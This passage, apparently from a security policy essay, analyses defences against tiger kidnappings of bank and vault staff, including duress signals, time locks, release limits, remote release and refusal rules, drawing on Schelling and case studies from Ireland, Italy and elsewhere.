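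*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) describes a system in which users log in by listening to a minute of music that gives them shivers while sensors record their heart rate and brain waves. In theory, fear would distort the response and the login would fail. The researchers simulated 100 login attempts using recordings from five students. All five genuine attempts succeeded. The system also accepted seven of the 75 attempts (9.33%) by a different person with different music. It rejected all five attempts by a different person with the right music, so it accepted 8.75% of all attempts by a different person.

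None of this tests resistance to coercion. Wolotsky and colleagues thought it would be unethical to threaten or deliberately stress anyone, so they relied instead on earlier research on how stress affects the body. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence that the system lets the right people in, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. At best, the experiment shows that the recordings carry some information about who is listening.

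A more basic objection is that a system that denies access to people under stress could also lock out legitimate users. In the online discussion *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"*, one commenter imagined a cash machine that refuses to pay out only when the customer is in a hurry and really needs the money, and another imagined losing access to email because of flu. Fear of a kidnapper may be hard to distinguish from the effects of illness, lateness or a bad morning at home. A keyholder called in at night to deal with an emergency is likely to be stressed, and the organisation may need the vault open at that moment.

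*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* proposes a different defense, a password that users learn unconsciously and so can't tell anyone. But as Wolotsky and colleagues point out, an attacker can force the victim to log in. Tiger kidnappers already do this, so such a password offers little protection against them.

*Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012) found that when people were coerced into helping somebody else regain access to an account, their skin conductance changed involuntarily. Their position is somewhat like that of a second keyholder whose colleague is begging for her code. She would probably be distressed even though nobody was threatening her, so a sensor might detect something that a duress code would miss, but it would presumably also react to ordinary stress.

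Wolotsky and colleagues also hoped that stress detection could expose insiders who falsely claim that someone forced them. A reliable test would have been useful for Ward or Yussman, both honest men who came under suspicion. But a stress reading would be poor evidence either way, because a thief robbing his own employer is also likely to be nervous, and an innocent person may become calmer after a night with his captors.

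If the sensor works, it also takes away a decision that a duress code leaves to the keyholder, which is whether sending a signal would endanger her family. The lock refuses to open when she is frightened, and a gang that has never heard of the sensor may think she is resisting. Gupta and Gao assumed that every attacker would know about the system and acknowledged that it could be dangerous otherwise.

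### What a useful response looks like

The response has to stay hidden from the captors for as long as they hold anyone. The plain-clothes police operation in the 1992 Wells Fargo case came close to this. An employer can't arrange such a response in the first ten minutes of an alarm, so it needs to agree a plan with the police beforehand. Under that plan, a duress signal should go to officers trained for kidnappings rather than simply send the nearest patrol car.

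The monitor should be able to see who sent the signal, where that person lives and who the other keyholders are. The most urgent task is to find out whether anyone is being held hostage, and checking a keyholder's home is more likely to reveal this than checking the vault. Discreet checks on all the keyholders' homes might also find a hostage family whose keyholder was too frightened to signal. The addresses would also be useful to a gang, so the monitor needs to protect them carefully.

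Telephoning the keyholder after a duress signal can catch a mistyped code, but it could give the employee away if a captor is listening. FARA exempts duress and hold-up alarms from its policy of making two verification calls. Elsewhere in the same document, however, it asks alarm companies to call the site before sending police to any duress or panic signal.

A sensible compromise is a routine-sounding call, ideally of a kind staff also receive on ordinary days, in which the keyholder can confirm the alarm with an agreed phrase. If she uses the phrase, the police can treat the kidnapping as real. If she answers normally, the monitor should keep the alarm active and continue the quiet checks, because a suspicious captor can order her to say everything is fine.

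Once the police know there are hostages, they may have to let the thieves take the money. They can follow it or make arrests after the hostages are safe, and if they fail, a bank can survive the loss. This approach works much less well when the thieves are stealing a secret, because they can copy it before the police catch them.

Staff should know most of this in advance. A keyholder who expects sirens will probably keep quiet, but has a better reason to signal after practising with the control room and if they trust the police to stay out of sight. So the employer can partly control the 0.3 in the sum above.

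## What do time locks and time delays achieve against hostage-takers?

A time lock can stop a gang from making a keyholder open a vault at night, and a time delay can deter a robber who wants to be gone in minutes. Neither achieves much by itself against a gang prepared to hold a family until morning. A delay helps against such a gang when, during the wait, someone the gang doesn't control learns of the request to open the vault and can cancel it.

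### How the locks work

A time lock keeps a safe shut during preset hours, whoever has the key or code. The mechanical time lock described in the British Post Office's *Operations Manual* (2008) has two clocks on the inside of the safe door. A postmaster who locks up at 6pm and wants to open at 8.30 the next morning sets the clocks for 14½ hours and shuts the door. After that, even he can't open the safe early. If one clock fails, the other still lets the safe open in the morning.

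A time delay works during business hours. The user turns the key or enters a valid code, then waits a fixed time before the door will open. Many locks allow only a few minutes to open the door before the user has to start again, so staff can't run the delay once in the morning and leave the safe ready to open all day.

Post Office branches usually set the time lock to end no more than 30 minutes before opening. The time delay was normally four minutes, or 15 in Northern Ireland, presumably because robbery was a bigger risk there. Some safes also had an inner compartment for bulk cash, with a 40-minute delay.

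Lock standards leave much about time locks and delays to the buyer. The European standard for high-security locks, EN 1300 (CEN's *Secure storage units*, 2023), makes time functions optional. The American standard, ULSE's *Delayed-Action Timelocks* (1999), covers automatic delays of at least five minutes, to protect against robbery, and manual locks that can keep a safe shut for 120 hours or more, enough to cover a long holiday weekend, to protect against burglary. The Canadian equivalent, ULC's *Timelocks*, sets no minimum delay, but its scope includes "other coercive actions" as well as burglary and robbery. It also forbids overriding an electronic lock's set time once the lock is active and the door is closed.

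That ban on overrides is important because EN 1300 lists a code for disabling the time set-up among its optional features. If such a code worked on a locked safe, kidnappers would have reason to target whoever held it. Staff also get round delays because waiting is a nuisance. Ontario requires every community pharmacy to keep narcotics in a safe with a delay of at least five minutes and no override. According to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy*, the College's investigators have found override codes, shorter delays, safe doors left open and drugs stored outside the safe. Some managers had falsely declared that they had installed a safe.

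### The case for making everyone wait

In the comments on his 2006 post about the Tonbridge robbery, Schneier wrote that time locks on bank vaults protect the families of bank managers. If a manager can't open the vault at 2am even under duress, a gang gains nothing by threatening him then, and he doesn't have to choose between his employer and his children.

This works only if the gang knows about the lock and believes it works. Otherwise, the gang may mistake the manager's truthful "I can't" for a refusal, which would endanger the manager. The Post Office and the Ontario College of Pharmacists tell staff to display notices about the locks, and the notices probably do as much for safety as the locks do.

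Dido Sevilla, the commenter who argued for extra keyholders, pointed out that a time lock also forces a gang to wait for opening time, when more witnesses and police are about. The Tonbridge gang reached the depot in the middle of the night, so a time lock on the vault might have ruled out that raid, though the depot had a night shift and may have needed the vault open.

The argument for a short delay during the day is mostly about ordinary robbers. If a robber expects to be out of a bank in three minutes, a 15-minute delay makes the robbery six times as long and gives the police a much better chance of arriving before it ends. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Bank Robbery* advises that slowing a robbery can make the robber feel more at risk, and that robbers sometimes give up as a result.

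Some robbers get more agitated when a time delay makes them wait. Jakleen Abdelmalak, an Ontario pharmacist whose shop was robbed twice in three days in 2022, thought that time-delay safes should help overall but could sometimes put staff at more risk. She said in insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone* that some robbers are already very anxious on arrival. Her worry is reasonable, and robbery counts can't settle it because they don't show how many people were hurt.

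### A gang that can wait

Probitas, the commenter who had argued with Sevilla about extra keyholders, also doubted that a time lock would have helped in Tonbridge. The gang had driven the manager's family around for hours and was in no hurry, so it could have timed the attack for when the vault would open.

The Post Office's own manual supports this objection. It presents the time lock as a deterrent to hostage-taking outside business hours, but its hostage policy describes criminals who seize a family at home and send the employee to work, usually the next morning. A time lock does not prevent that, so it is unsurprising that Control Risks found time locks less effective against tiger kidnappings than against other crimes.

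A time lock may make things worse for the families whom gangs still seize. Without one, a gang might finish by midnight instead of holding the family overnight. Control Risks noted in IFSEC Insider that when the robbery is due the next day, gangs deprive their victims of sleep to force them to cooperate. So Schneier's claim holds only if time locks deter enough kidnappings to make up for the longer ordeal in those that still happen. They probably do for modest sums, but nobody has measured the effect.

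Short delays add very little to a long kidnapping. The Northern Bank gang had control for about 24 hours, so a 30-minute delay would have lengthened its exposure by about 2%. Suppose a gang has a 0.8 chance of going unnoticed for 24 hours, and the risk of discovery is the same in every hour. A 30-minute delay would lower that chance to 0.796. The delay would have to last 24 hours to lower it to 0.64, as adding a second household did in the earlier model.

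Even 2% is a high estimate, because the two keyholders were alone with the vault and could have started the delay while the van was still on its way. The gang may not have had to wait at all.

### Who learns of the request

In that calculation, the delay helps only by giving a neighbour or passer-by slightly longer to notice something by chance. It can help much more if the request to open the vault itself alerts someone outside the gang's control who can act before the wait ends.

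A silent delay postpones the vault's opening without alerting anyone else. A delay with notice sends a control room an automatic alert showing who has asked to open the vault, when, and for how much. The control room can make checks or call the police, but the vault still opens when the delay ends. If the control room also has a veto, it can cancel the request.

The table compares the three for a gang that has a 0.8 chance of success without any of them. It assumes that notice alone stops half of the thefts the control room recognises, and that a veto stops them all. These figures are invented, like the others in the model.

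| Type of delay | Gang's chance if the control room recognises half of coerced requests | Gang's chance if it recognises one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With notice | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| With notice and veto | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The veto helps a lot in the first column but does almost nothing in the second, so an organisation gains very little by adding a veto if its holder has no way to tell a coerced request from a normal one.

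Recognising coercion is hard when requests are routine. If a site sends a notice each time it opens its vault, twice a day, and a gang coerces somebody there once in 50 years, about one notice in 36,500 will be cause for alarm, and nobody will read them carefully. If the site sends notices only for unusually large releases, and there are ten of those a year, about one in 500 will be cause for alarm. In Belfast, a notice that staff had opened the vault on the Monday before Christmas would have looked routine, but a notice that two people were about to release more than £20 million in the evening, after the other staff had gone home, should have worried anyone.

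Unlike a duress code, an automatic notice goes out even if every keyholder is too frightened to signal, and a gang that knows about it has less reason to blame a keyholder. But the gang can make a keyholder phone the control room with a cover story, so the control room needs to check the story with somebody else. For a large shipment of cash, it could ask the branch due to receive it.

The wait also has to be long enough for someone to see the notice. Under a veto, the vault opens unless someone objects, so a sleeping recipient or a lost message helps the gang. If each recipient has an independent 90% chance of seeing the notice in time, a single recipient will miss it in one request in ten on average, while three recipients will all miss it in one in 1,000.

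Post Office staff could cancel the 40-minute delay on the inner compartment using a button on the compartment itself. This helps someone who has made a mistake, but it doesn't let anyone elsewhere stop the opening during a kidnapping, because only the coerced keyholder and anyone standing next to her can reach the button.

A veto holder who suspects a kidnapping faces much the same choice as the colleagues in Dublin who saw the photograph. She may decide that cancelling would endanger the hostages and let the delay run out. If the rule is well known beforehand, she is more likely to cancel, and the gang is more likely to believe that the keyholder couldn't prevent the cancellation.

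### Limits on what one opening can release

A delay protects more when each opening releases only a limited amount. If each opening releases at most L and requires a wait of D hours, a gang that controls the staff for T hours gets about L × T/D. The employee at the Bank of Ireland took out about €7.6 million in one trip. With a limit of €250,000 and a 40-minute delay per opening, removing the same sum would have taken 31 openings and almost 21 hours.

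In the earlier model, seizing two households pays only if the haul is worth more than £312,500. A limit of £39,000 an hour would keep the haul from an eight-hour shift just below that. A small bank branch could perhaps operate under such a limit, but a cash centre that supplies many branches, like the Northern Bank's, could not. A limit can't be much lower than the largest amount staff legitimately need, unless larger releases go through a slower route with more checks.

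Retail limits are mainly a defence against robbery at the counter. In 2008 the Post Office allowed up to £600 at a counter without a security screen. Its *Operational Training Guide* (2023) raised this to £1,000, with £2,500 behind a screen, and advised staff not to open the safe in the last half hour before closing. In BankersOnline's *Time Delay Locks* (2001), a discussion among American bankers, one recalled keeping large notes in a time-locked vault and small ones in a day vault, so that a robber would think he had taken far more than he had. This would be less likely to fool a gang holding hostages, because it can count the money before releasing them.

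### Whether robberies fell or moved

*Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) provides the most detailed evidence, using police records on state-run betting shops in Victoria, Australia. The shops installed time-lock cash boxes in late 1980, a year later limited each till to A$500, and put time locks on their main safes in late 1987. Robberies fell from 47 in 1980 to 20 in 1981 and stayed at or below 16 until 1986. They jumped to 28 in 1987, before the shops installed the new safe locks, and fell to 14 in 1988. Over the same decade, bank robberies rose from 35 to a peak of 129, then fell to 61.

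Robberies fell by 20% across all commercial premises in 1981, so some of the drop in betting-shop robberies was part of a general decline. But betting-shop robberies fell by 57%, and it is hard to see what else would explain so large a difference. Clarke and McGrath estimated that by the end of 1986 the cash boxes had saved about A$250,000 more than they cost. That estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the boxes, and the average amount stolen had already more than halved in 1980, mostly before they arrived.

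The robbers may have moved to other targets. Australian robbers said in interviews that they would switch to other premises if one kind became harder to rob, and bank robberies in Victoria rose sharply after 1981. But those robberies fell slightly in 1981 itself, the year when betting shops improved most, so a direct move from betting shops to banks seems unlikely.

Clarke and McGrath also cite mixed results from the United States. Safes and flat fares almost eliminated robberies of bus drivers in New York, though robberies on the subway may have increased slightly. But in Florida, convenience stores with signs advertising a time-release or drop safe were no less likely to be robbed than others.

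Canadian pharmacies offer more recent evidence. British Columbia required time-delay safes in 2015, and pharmacy robberies there fell from 36 in 2013/14 to two in 2016/17, according to Blue Line's *Time delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community*. Alberta followed in July 2022, and by the following January pharmacy robberies in Calgary had fallen by 80%. Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025) reports that robberies in Peel, an Ontario region next to Toronto, fell by 59% in 2023 and another 75% in 2024. The force had recorded rises of 234% in 2021 and 400% in 2022, so even after both falls there were about 70% more robberies than in 2020. Part of Peel's improvement may just be the end of an exceptional wave, but similar falls in three provinces at different times are more persuasive than any one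 of them.

All of this concerns robbers who walk in and demand money or drugs, and most of them plan very little. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, fewer than 20% of bank robbers look over their target beforehand. Tiger kidnappers watch their victims for weeks, so they have probably planned around a delay that would surprise an ordinary robber. But they seem to respond to how well protected a target is. Control Risks reported in 2008 that gangs had begun to turn from banks to fast food chains and busy shops, where security was weaker.

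## Can the power to open be given to people the attackers cannot reach?

An organisation can give the power to open its vault to staff at another site, so that a gang holding everyone who works at the vault still can't get in. But the gang can send those staff a photograph of a hostage, so the arrangement protects against an openly made threat only if they still refuse to open the vault. People in similar positions have often given in, and it is debatable whether they should refuse.

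### How remote release works

Suppose a cash centre has remote release, meaning that someone at another site must approve or perform the opening. An employee at the vault asks to take out £200,000 for a branch. An operator in a control room in another city checks the cameras to see who is at the vault and whether anyone there shouldn't be. She then rings the employee back on a number the company has on file, which stops an impostor from phoning in a request. The call also gives the employee a chance to use a duress phrase.

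Next she checks that the branch ordered the money. If it did, she releases the lock from her end and the employee enters his own code. For a larger sum, a second operator might have to agree. If something is wrong, she leaves the vault shut and starts the procedure for a suspected kidnapping.

The check with the branch matters most, because a coerced employee may be alone on camera and under orders to sound normal.

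Control Risks regards this kind of arrangement as the benchmark for high-risk sites. In IFSEC Insider, the consultancy specified remote dual or triple control, run by the company's own staff, with a clear duress procedure. It thought monitoring by an outside company would also work if combined with personal security for the employees most at risk. Control Risks sells security advice and gave no figures on how sites with remote control had fared, but its reasoning fits the cases it studied, in which gangs depended on someone in the building who could open the vault.

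The operator also needs to be independent of the site's management. Control Risks recommends that contract guards at a bank report to a manager at their own company rather than to the site manager, so that a coerced site manager can't use his influence over them to help the robbery. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to remote operators. An operator 100 miles away whose promotion depends on the manager phoning her may find it almost as hard to refuse him as a colleague in the same room would.

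### Which routes it closes

Remote release closes the main routes by which gangs have beaten two keyholders, but each of them has a counterpart at the control room.

| Route past two keyholders | What remote release changes | What the control room must now guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing both keyholders at home | The two of them can't open the vault | The seizure of an operator as well |
| A colleague helping out of sympathy | Colleagues at the site can't open the vault either | An appeal to the operator's sympathy |
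| Staff obeying a coerced manager | The operator doesn't report to him | An order from someone senior enough to overrule the operator |
| Waiting at the site for the second keyholder | The operator never comes to the site | An attack on the control room itself |
| Learning from the rota whom to seize | The site's rota no longer names everyone needed | A leak of the control room's rota |

Most of the risks in the right-hand column are probably smaller than those they replace. A gang that wants to seize an operator has to work in two cities, and if requests go to whichever of 20 operators is free, it can't be sure of seizing the one who will handle its request. In Tonbridge the gang could overpower the operator as soon as he had let them in, because the control room was inside the depot and not in another city.

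Giving one control room the power to open many branches makes its staff a more valuable target than the staff of any one branch. If it serves 40 branches with £250,000 in each, its staff control access to £10 million. A gang would still need people at each branch to carry the money away, and a limit on each release would reduce the danger further.

The company also has to plan for failures of the link to the control room. If the fallback is a spare key in the site manager's desk, he can open the vault himself, and a gang again has a reason to seize his family.

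### Hidden threats and open ones

A gang facing remote release can hide the coercion or reveal it. If the gang hides it, the employee must make the request seem routine. The operator may well approve an ordinary amount, but she should refuse a request on the scale of the Northern Bank robbery that no branch has ordered. So a gang that hides the coercion can get only about as much as an honest employee could plausibly request.

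An employee who asks for more than the normal release limit has to explain that a gang has his family. A company needs a refusal rule that forbids approvers to release the asset even when a gang threatens hostages. Without one, limits on normal releases don't achieve much, because the employee can ask for an exception and an approver may well grant it.

The nearest thing to a real test was a 2006 robbery in Dublin. A four-man gang held a 23-year-old employee of National Irish Bank and members of his family during a 14-hour ordeal, and made him take cash from the bank's Killester branch, according to The Irish Times' *Hunt continues for kidnappers who held family*. The bank itself agreed to open the safe and not to tell the police, because it believed the threat to the family was serious, according to the Irish Examiner's *Bank agreed to open safe after employee’s family were held hostage*.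 The gang got away with up to €300,000. The Irish Examiner's *Commissioner criticises NIB for failing to inform gardaí of raid* reported that the head of the Irish police criticised the bank for denying his officers the chance to plan an operation.

People whom the gang had not seized apparently made the bank's decision, and they gave in. They are hard to blame, since €300,000 is a small sum for a bank to pay for a family's safety. But a rule that binds only the operator is not enough, because if an executive can waive it by phone, the gang will make the employee ask the executive to do so.

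### Schelling's argument

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that having less power can make a person safer, because someone who knows beforehand that the person can't comply has no reason to threaten him. Schneier's point about time locks is a specific case of this argument.

Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and signs on trucks announcing that the driver can't control the alarm and locks. Yale, where he taught, protected its instructors similarly by not letting them change a grade once it was on record, which gave students less reason to plead or threaten for a better one.

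Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate". A manager with a time-locked vault is unable to comply. A relative whom the kidnappers can't contact is unavailable. Schelling suggested, as a perhaps impractical idea, that a law confining all of a victim's friends and relatives might make ransom kidnapping unprofitable. In *The Art of Commitment*, he made the same point about someone who can't hear or understand a threat. Refusal is the weakest protection, because someone who can comply might change her mind.

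With remote release, the employee at the vault cannot open it, but the operator still can and has to choose not to. Schelling noticed this problem with commitments that depend on a third party. In his example, a house buyer makes a binding bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller can offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. The bet only moves the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to concede. Remote release likewise moves the kidnappers' demand from the employee to the operator.

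A company can build its system so that control room operators can release only money that a branch ordered the day before. The operators then cannot meet a sudden demand, even if they want to. The company can also route calls from the site to someone who cannot release anything, so that the person with that power never hears the employee's pleas.

Schelling's argument also gives a reason to consider an outside monitoring company. He observed that a party in many negotiations can refuse more convincingly, because conceding in one would weaken it in the others. A monitoring company that guards 500 vaults would damage its whole business if it became known for giving in, whereas a bank with a single cash centre has less to lose. But the bank might press the company to make an exception, and the company would find it hard to refuse its own customer.

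### Whether a gang would believe it

Schelling stressed that a party should show its obstinacy before the other side makes its threat. If a gang believes the refusal rule only after it has taken a family hostage, the rule has failed to protect the family and may leave them worse off.

The earlier model shows how firmly the gang has to believe it. Suppose again that seizing one household costs £100,000 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and let q be the gang's estimate of the chance that the control room will give in. The attack pays if 0.8 × q × V is more than £100,000, where V is the amount the gang would get. For £250,000, the gang must think the control room is more likely than not to give in. For the £26.5 million taken from the Northern Bank, a chance of about one in 200 is enough.

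So a refusal rule that is believable but not certain can protect a small branch, while a national cash centre needs one that gangs regard as practically unbreakable. Few organisations could earn that reputation. Capping each release helps a great deal because it lowers V. If nobody in the control room can release more than £250,000, the gang again needs to expect success about half the time.

Gangs in Ireland had little reason to expect banks to refuse them. The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, told the Irish parliament that banks and police had agreed protocols for these kidnappings, but that the police kept them secret for security reasons (Oireachtas, 2009). Gangs could therefore judge how a bank would respond only from past cases, and the best-known were National Irish Bank in 2006 and the Bank of Ireland in February 2009. It would have made more sense to announce that staff could not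 release large sums and that the control room would not, and to keep only the details secret.

### Whether an operator would hold firm

The operator has some advantages over a colleague at the site. She probably doesn't know the employee or his children, she isn't standing next to him, and she can cite a rule. But she can still hear his voice, and if she refuses and a child dies, she will have to live with that.

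Evidence from the other cases is mixed. At two of the American credit unions attacked in 2015, a superior called the police or refused outright. In Dublin the colleagues helped. According to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern ‘concerned’ over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*, more than two hours seem to have passed before officials told the police about a later kidnapping at the same bank, despite the protocol and the publicity about the earlier robbery. None of these people was a trained operator with a clear order to refuse, so trained operators might do better, but it would be unwise to assume that nearly all of them would refuse.

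After a meeting with the minister in November 2009, Irish banks agreed to rely less on their staff's resolve by limiting employees' access to large sums. They did this partly in the hope that it would help staff "act dispassionately", according to The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed*. The kidnappings continued. In 2010 a gang took a bank worker's housemate hostage and got €200,000, according to The Irish Times' *€200,000 stolen as housemate of bank worker held hostage*, far less than the €7.6 million taken in February 2009. The limits should reduce losses, but one case can't show that they made the difference.

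### Refusal rules in prisons and at nuclear sites

Prisons have the clearest working examples of refusal rules. Under the US Bureau of Prisons' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), still in force in July 2026, negotiators may not agree to release captors from custody, give them weapons, exchange hostages or grant immunity from prosecution. Captive staff have no authority, and their colleagues must disregard their orders. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office applies the same rule about orders to everyone, whatever their rank.

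A company could copy the prison rule about authority almost word for word. A manager held by a gang would then have no authority to order a release, and an operator who ignored him would not be disobeying her boss. But a kidnapped bank manager may look free, whereas in a prison everyone can usually see who is a hostage. So the company's rule would have to apply as soon as an operator suspects coercion, and protect her from punishment if she turns out to be wrong.

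Prisons also separate talking from deciding. Federal prison negotiators cannot make decisions and act only as go-betweens, and the warden usually stays out of the negotiation. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office wants hostage-takers in its jails to understand that someone else has authority over the negotiator. The negotiator can then be sympathetic and keep them talking without being able to grant their demands. This is a good model for a control room, where one person could talk to the coerced employee while another, who never speaks to him, controls the lock.

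These rules still aim to protect hostages. The Bureau of Prisons lists freeing them safely as a primary objective, alongside regaining control of the prison. It forbids only a few concessions, which presumably leaves room to bargain over other things. A bank could similarly refuse to open the vault while doing everything else it could to get the family back.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department policy *Hostages* is blunter, forbidding inmates to bargain with hostages' lives and anyone to pay a ransom. It still allows exceptions. These are humane and probably unavoidable, but they give a hostage-taker some reason to hope for one.

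Refusing is easier in a prison than in a tiger kidnapping. Inmates who take hostages are already surrounded and want to get out, so they can gain nothing lasting by killing a hostage, and officers can wait. Tiger kidnappers are free and may be holding a family at an unknown location. None of these prison rules comes with figures on how often inmates take hostages or what happens to the hostages, so the rules' long survival shows that institutions can maintain a policy of refusal, but not that the policy keeps people safe.

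Prison staff have also objected to working under a rule that hostage-takers' demands must be refused. In 2014 the United States released five Guantanamo detainees in exchange for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, and President Obama said that the country never leaves its men and women in uniform behind. *Negotiating hostages*, an opinion article on Corrections1, a website for prison staff, criticized that remark because prison officers also wear a uniform and work under rules that might leave them behind. Exceptions like the Bergdahl exchange make a refusal rule seem unfair to the people it still covers, and may also make it less believable.

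A refusal rule seems most natural at nuclear weapons sites, since no hostage's life could justify handing over a warhead. The US Department of Defense's *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (1988) gave priority to protecting the weapons and forbade anyone to be alone with one. Both members of a pair had to be able to spot an incorrect procedure, which guards against mistakes and disloyalty more than against coercion. The detailed rules are in the department's *Nuclear Weapon Security Manual* (2009), a controlled document, so outsiders can't check what guards must do if someone takes hostages.

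### Italy's asset freeze

Laws against paying ransoms are refusal rules for a whole country. In March 1991 Italy made it compulsory to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families. Until then, individual magistrates could decide whether to do so. The freeze was meant to remove the kidnappers' motive by leaving the family unable to pay.

Kidnapping did fade away in Italy, but the law probably explains little of this. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of kidnappings by the Calabrian mafia and others, counted an average of 46 a year in Italy from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year over the following decade. Most of the fall therefore came before the law. Barbieri and Mete give more weight to political pressure, tougher prison terms and changes in police methods, including an operation at Luino in which officers killed four would-be kidnappers.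 They think the drugs trade, which was less risky, also played some part.

The freeze also failed to make families truly unable to pay, as Schelling's argument requires. Barbieri and Mete consider it highly likely that ransom payments continued, sometimes with secret state money. When magistrates froze a family's assets, relatives often felt betrayed and looked for other ways to pay. A bank has an easier task than a government because it needs to control only its own vault, not every family's access to savings and help from friends.

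The kidnapping of Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988 shows how badly a partial refusal to pay can go. His family paid a billion lire that August, which the kidnappers called a first instalment. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the law did not yet require it. He later sent armed officers to a ransom handover instead of the money, and they wounded and captured one of the kidnappers. Casella freed himself in January 1990, after 743 days. His captors had already learned that the family would pay, so the later refusal did not remove their reason for holding him.

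Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. After 1991 there were fewer kidnappings, and they were either very short or very long, with the long ones averaging about 200 days. One explanation is that some kidnappers hurried to collect the ransom before the authorities could act, while others had to wait for families to find money elsewhere.

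A simple comparison showed no clear effect of the law on how long kidnappings lasted. After Detotto and colleagues adjusted for a long-term rise in the length of kidnappings, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it. They also report that the law made kidnappings of four days or less more common, but the estimated effect is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, effectively zero. Only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law, so none of these results is very secure.

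Whether the freeze got hostages killed matters more, but the Sardinian study can't show this because it left out the 28 victims who died. Across Italy, 79 of 654 victims died (12%), and Barbieri and Mete saw no marked change in the death rate over time apart from a brief spike in 1989. This is mildly reassuring, but if most families still found a way to pay, few kidnappers were actually refused. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but could lead to more deaths and longer captivity.

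### The hostages now and the hostages later

On the day of the Bank of Ireland robbery, Ahern complained that the bank should have called the police before the money left. He wanted officers to have time to prepare a response, according to The Irish Times' *Banks pledge review of security*. Calling them first did not necessarily mean refusing to hand over the money, so the Irish protocol was milder than a refusal rule. According to the same report, the bank rang the police after its employee had left, but other accounts say they first heard of the robbery from the employee himself.

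The bank's chief executive told staff that day that their safety and well-being were always the priority, RTÉ reported, and a spokesman said much the same in November. Ahern did not dispute that aim, but argued that calling the police was in the hostages' own interest, because otherwise the gang alone would decide what happened to them. That may be right when the police can work unseen, but he offered no figures, and a relative who has heard a gang threaten to kill if the police come could reasonably disagree.

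His other argument, which he made to the Oireachtas in November, was that attempts would stop only when they failed, and that ending them would protect innocent employees from later kidnappings. Irish police officers said the same. One told The Irish Times, in *Ahern seeks tiger robbery report*, that when one gang gets away with money, others tend to try it too. An officer also said that banks had followed the protocol in other recent attempts, and that this had led to arrests and foiled some of the raids.

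There is some evidence of imitation elsewhere. *Home Invasion/Hostage Vault Robberies*, a 1997 article by Blake, a bank security officer and former FBI agent, described a wave of these crimes in the American South in which gangs copied one fugitive's methods. Members of one teenage gang had learned the methods in a youth detention centre. Losses had grown to more than half a million dollars for the latest victims. Detotto and colleagues also cite an estimate that each concession to terrorists who take hostages leads to two or three more abductions. Terrorists often want publicity as well as money, so the figure may not apply to robbers, but conceding to robbers probably also leads to more abductions.

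Blake's article also supports the case against a refusal rule. When it was written, no manager or relative had been physically injured in that wave, and in most of the cases he described, the staff were under orders to comply. If hostages nearly always come home when the bank pays, a refusal rule has to prevent many kidnappings to justify its risks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without the rule there would be ten kidnappings in a decade, each with a 1% chance that a hostage dies, and that refusal raises this chance to 5%. The rule then saves lives only if it cuts the number of kidnappings below two. In general, if refusal makes each kidnapping five times as deadly, the rule must prevent more than four-fifths of them to save lives. The rule may also shift some kidnappings to companies without one.

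How deadly refusal would be depends on whether gangs carry out their threats. Killing a hostage after the control room has refused does not open the vault, and it turns a kidnapping into a murder. Schelling observed that people who make such threats often have no reason to carry them out except to protect a reputation for doing so. An anonymous gang that robs once has little reputation to protect, while a gang that plans more robberies may have a reason to kill. Kidnappers do seem to respond to such incentives. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths in Italian kidnappings became more common after the state raised the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder, and less common after it raised the penalty for murder.

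A refusal rule raises a moral problem even if it deters kidnappers perfectly. An employee can accept the rule when she takes the job, but her children have not agreed to it. Critics of bans on ransom payments similarly object that such laws punish the victim instead of the criminal. The employee might sensibly want the rule before any kidnapping, because it makes her family a less attractive target. Once a gang has her children, she will want an exception, but the rule won't protect anyone if companies grant exceptions.

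Kidnapping can cause psychological harm as well as death. Control Risks reports that victims may need long-term counselling, and Detotto and colleagues cite interviews with 24 Sardinian kidnap victims that found raised rates of post-traumatic stress disorder. Victims can suffer this harm even when the bank pays and everyone comes home, so a policy of paying limits the physical danger but does not prevent the psychological harm. This harm strengthens the case for rules that prevent kidnappings, but it also means that a rule does more damage if it fails to prevent them and makes them last longer.

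The employer's duty of care supports arguments on both sides of the dispute. After a tiger kidnapping, investigators may ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. Control Risks warned that British companies could face liability under the corporate manslaughter law if a gross breach of that duty caused a death. A company that refuses to pay might have to defend the decision to a dead hostage's family. But a company that lets a junior employee open a vault full of cash also exposes him and his relatives to danger every working day.

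The best way to meet that duty is probably to make refusal as rare as possible. A company can reduce the amount any one release can yield, advertise that its staff cannot exceed it, and take the decision away from frightened individuals. It can also protect the homes of staff who remain at risk. Control Risks suggests monitored alarms, including wearable ones, and stronger doors and locks. If the company adopts a refusal rule, it should tell staff before they take the job and let them discuss it with their families.

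## What do kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders show about shared digital keys?

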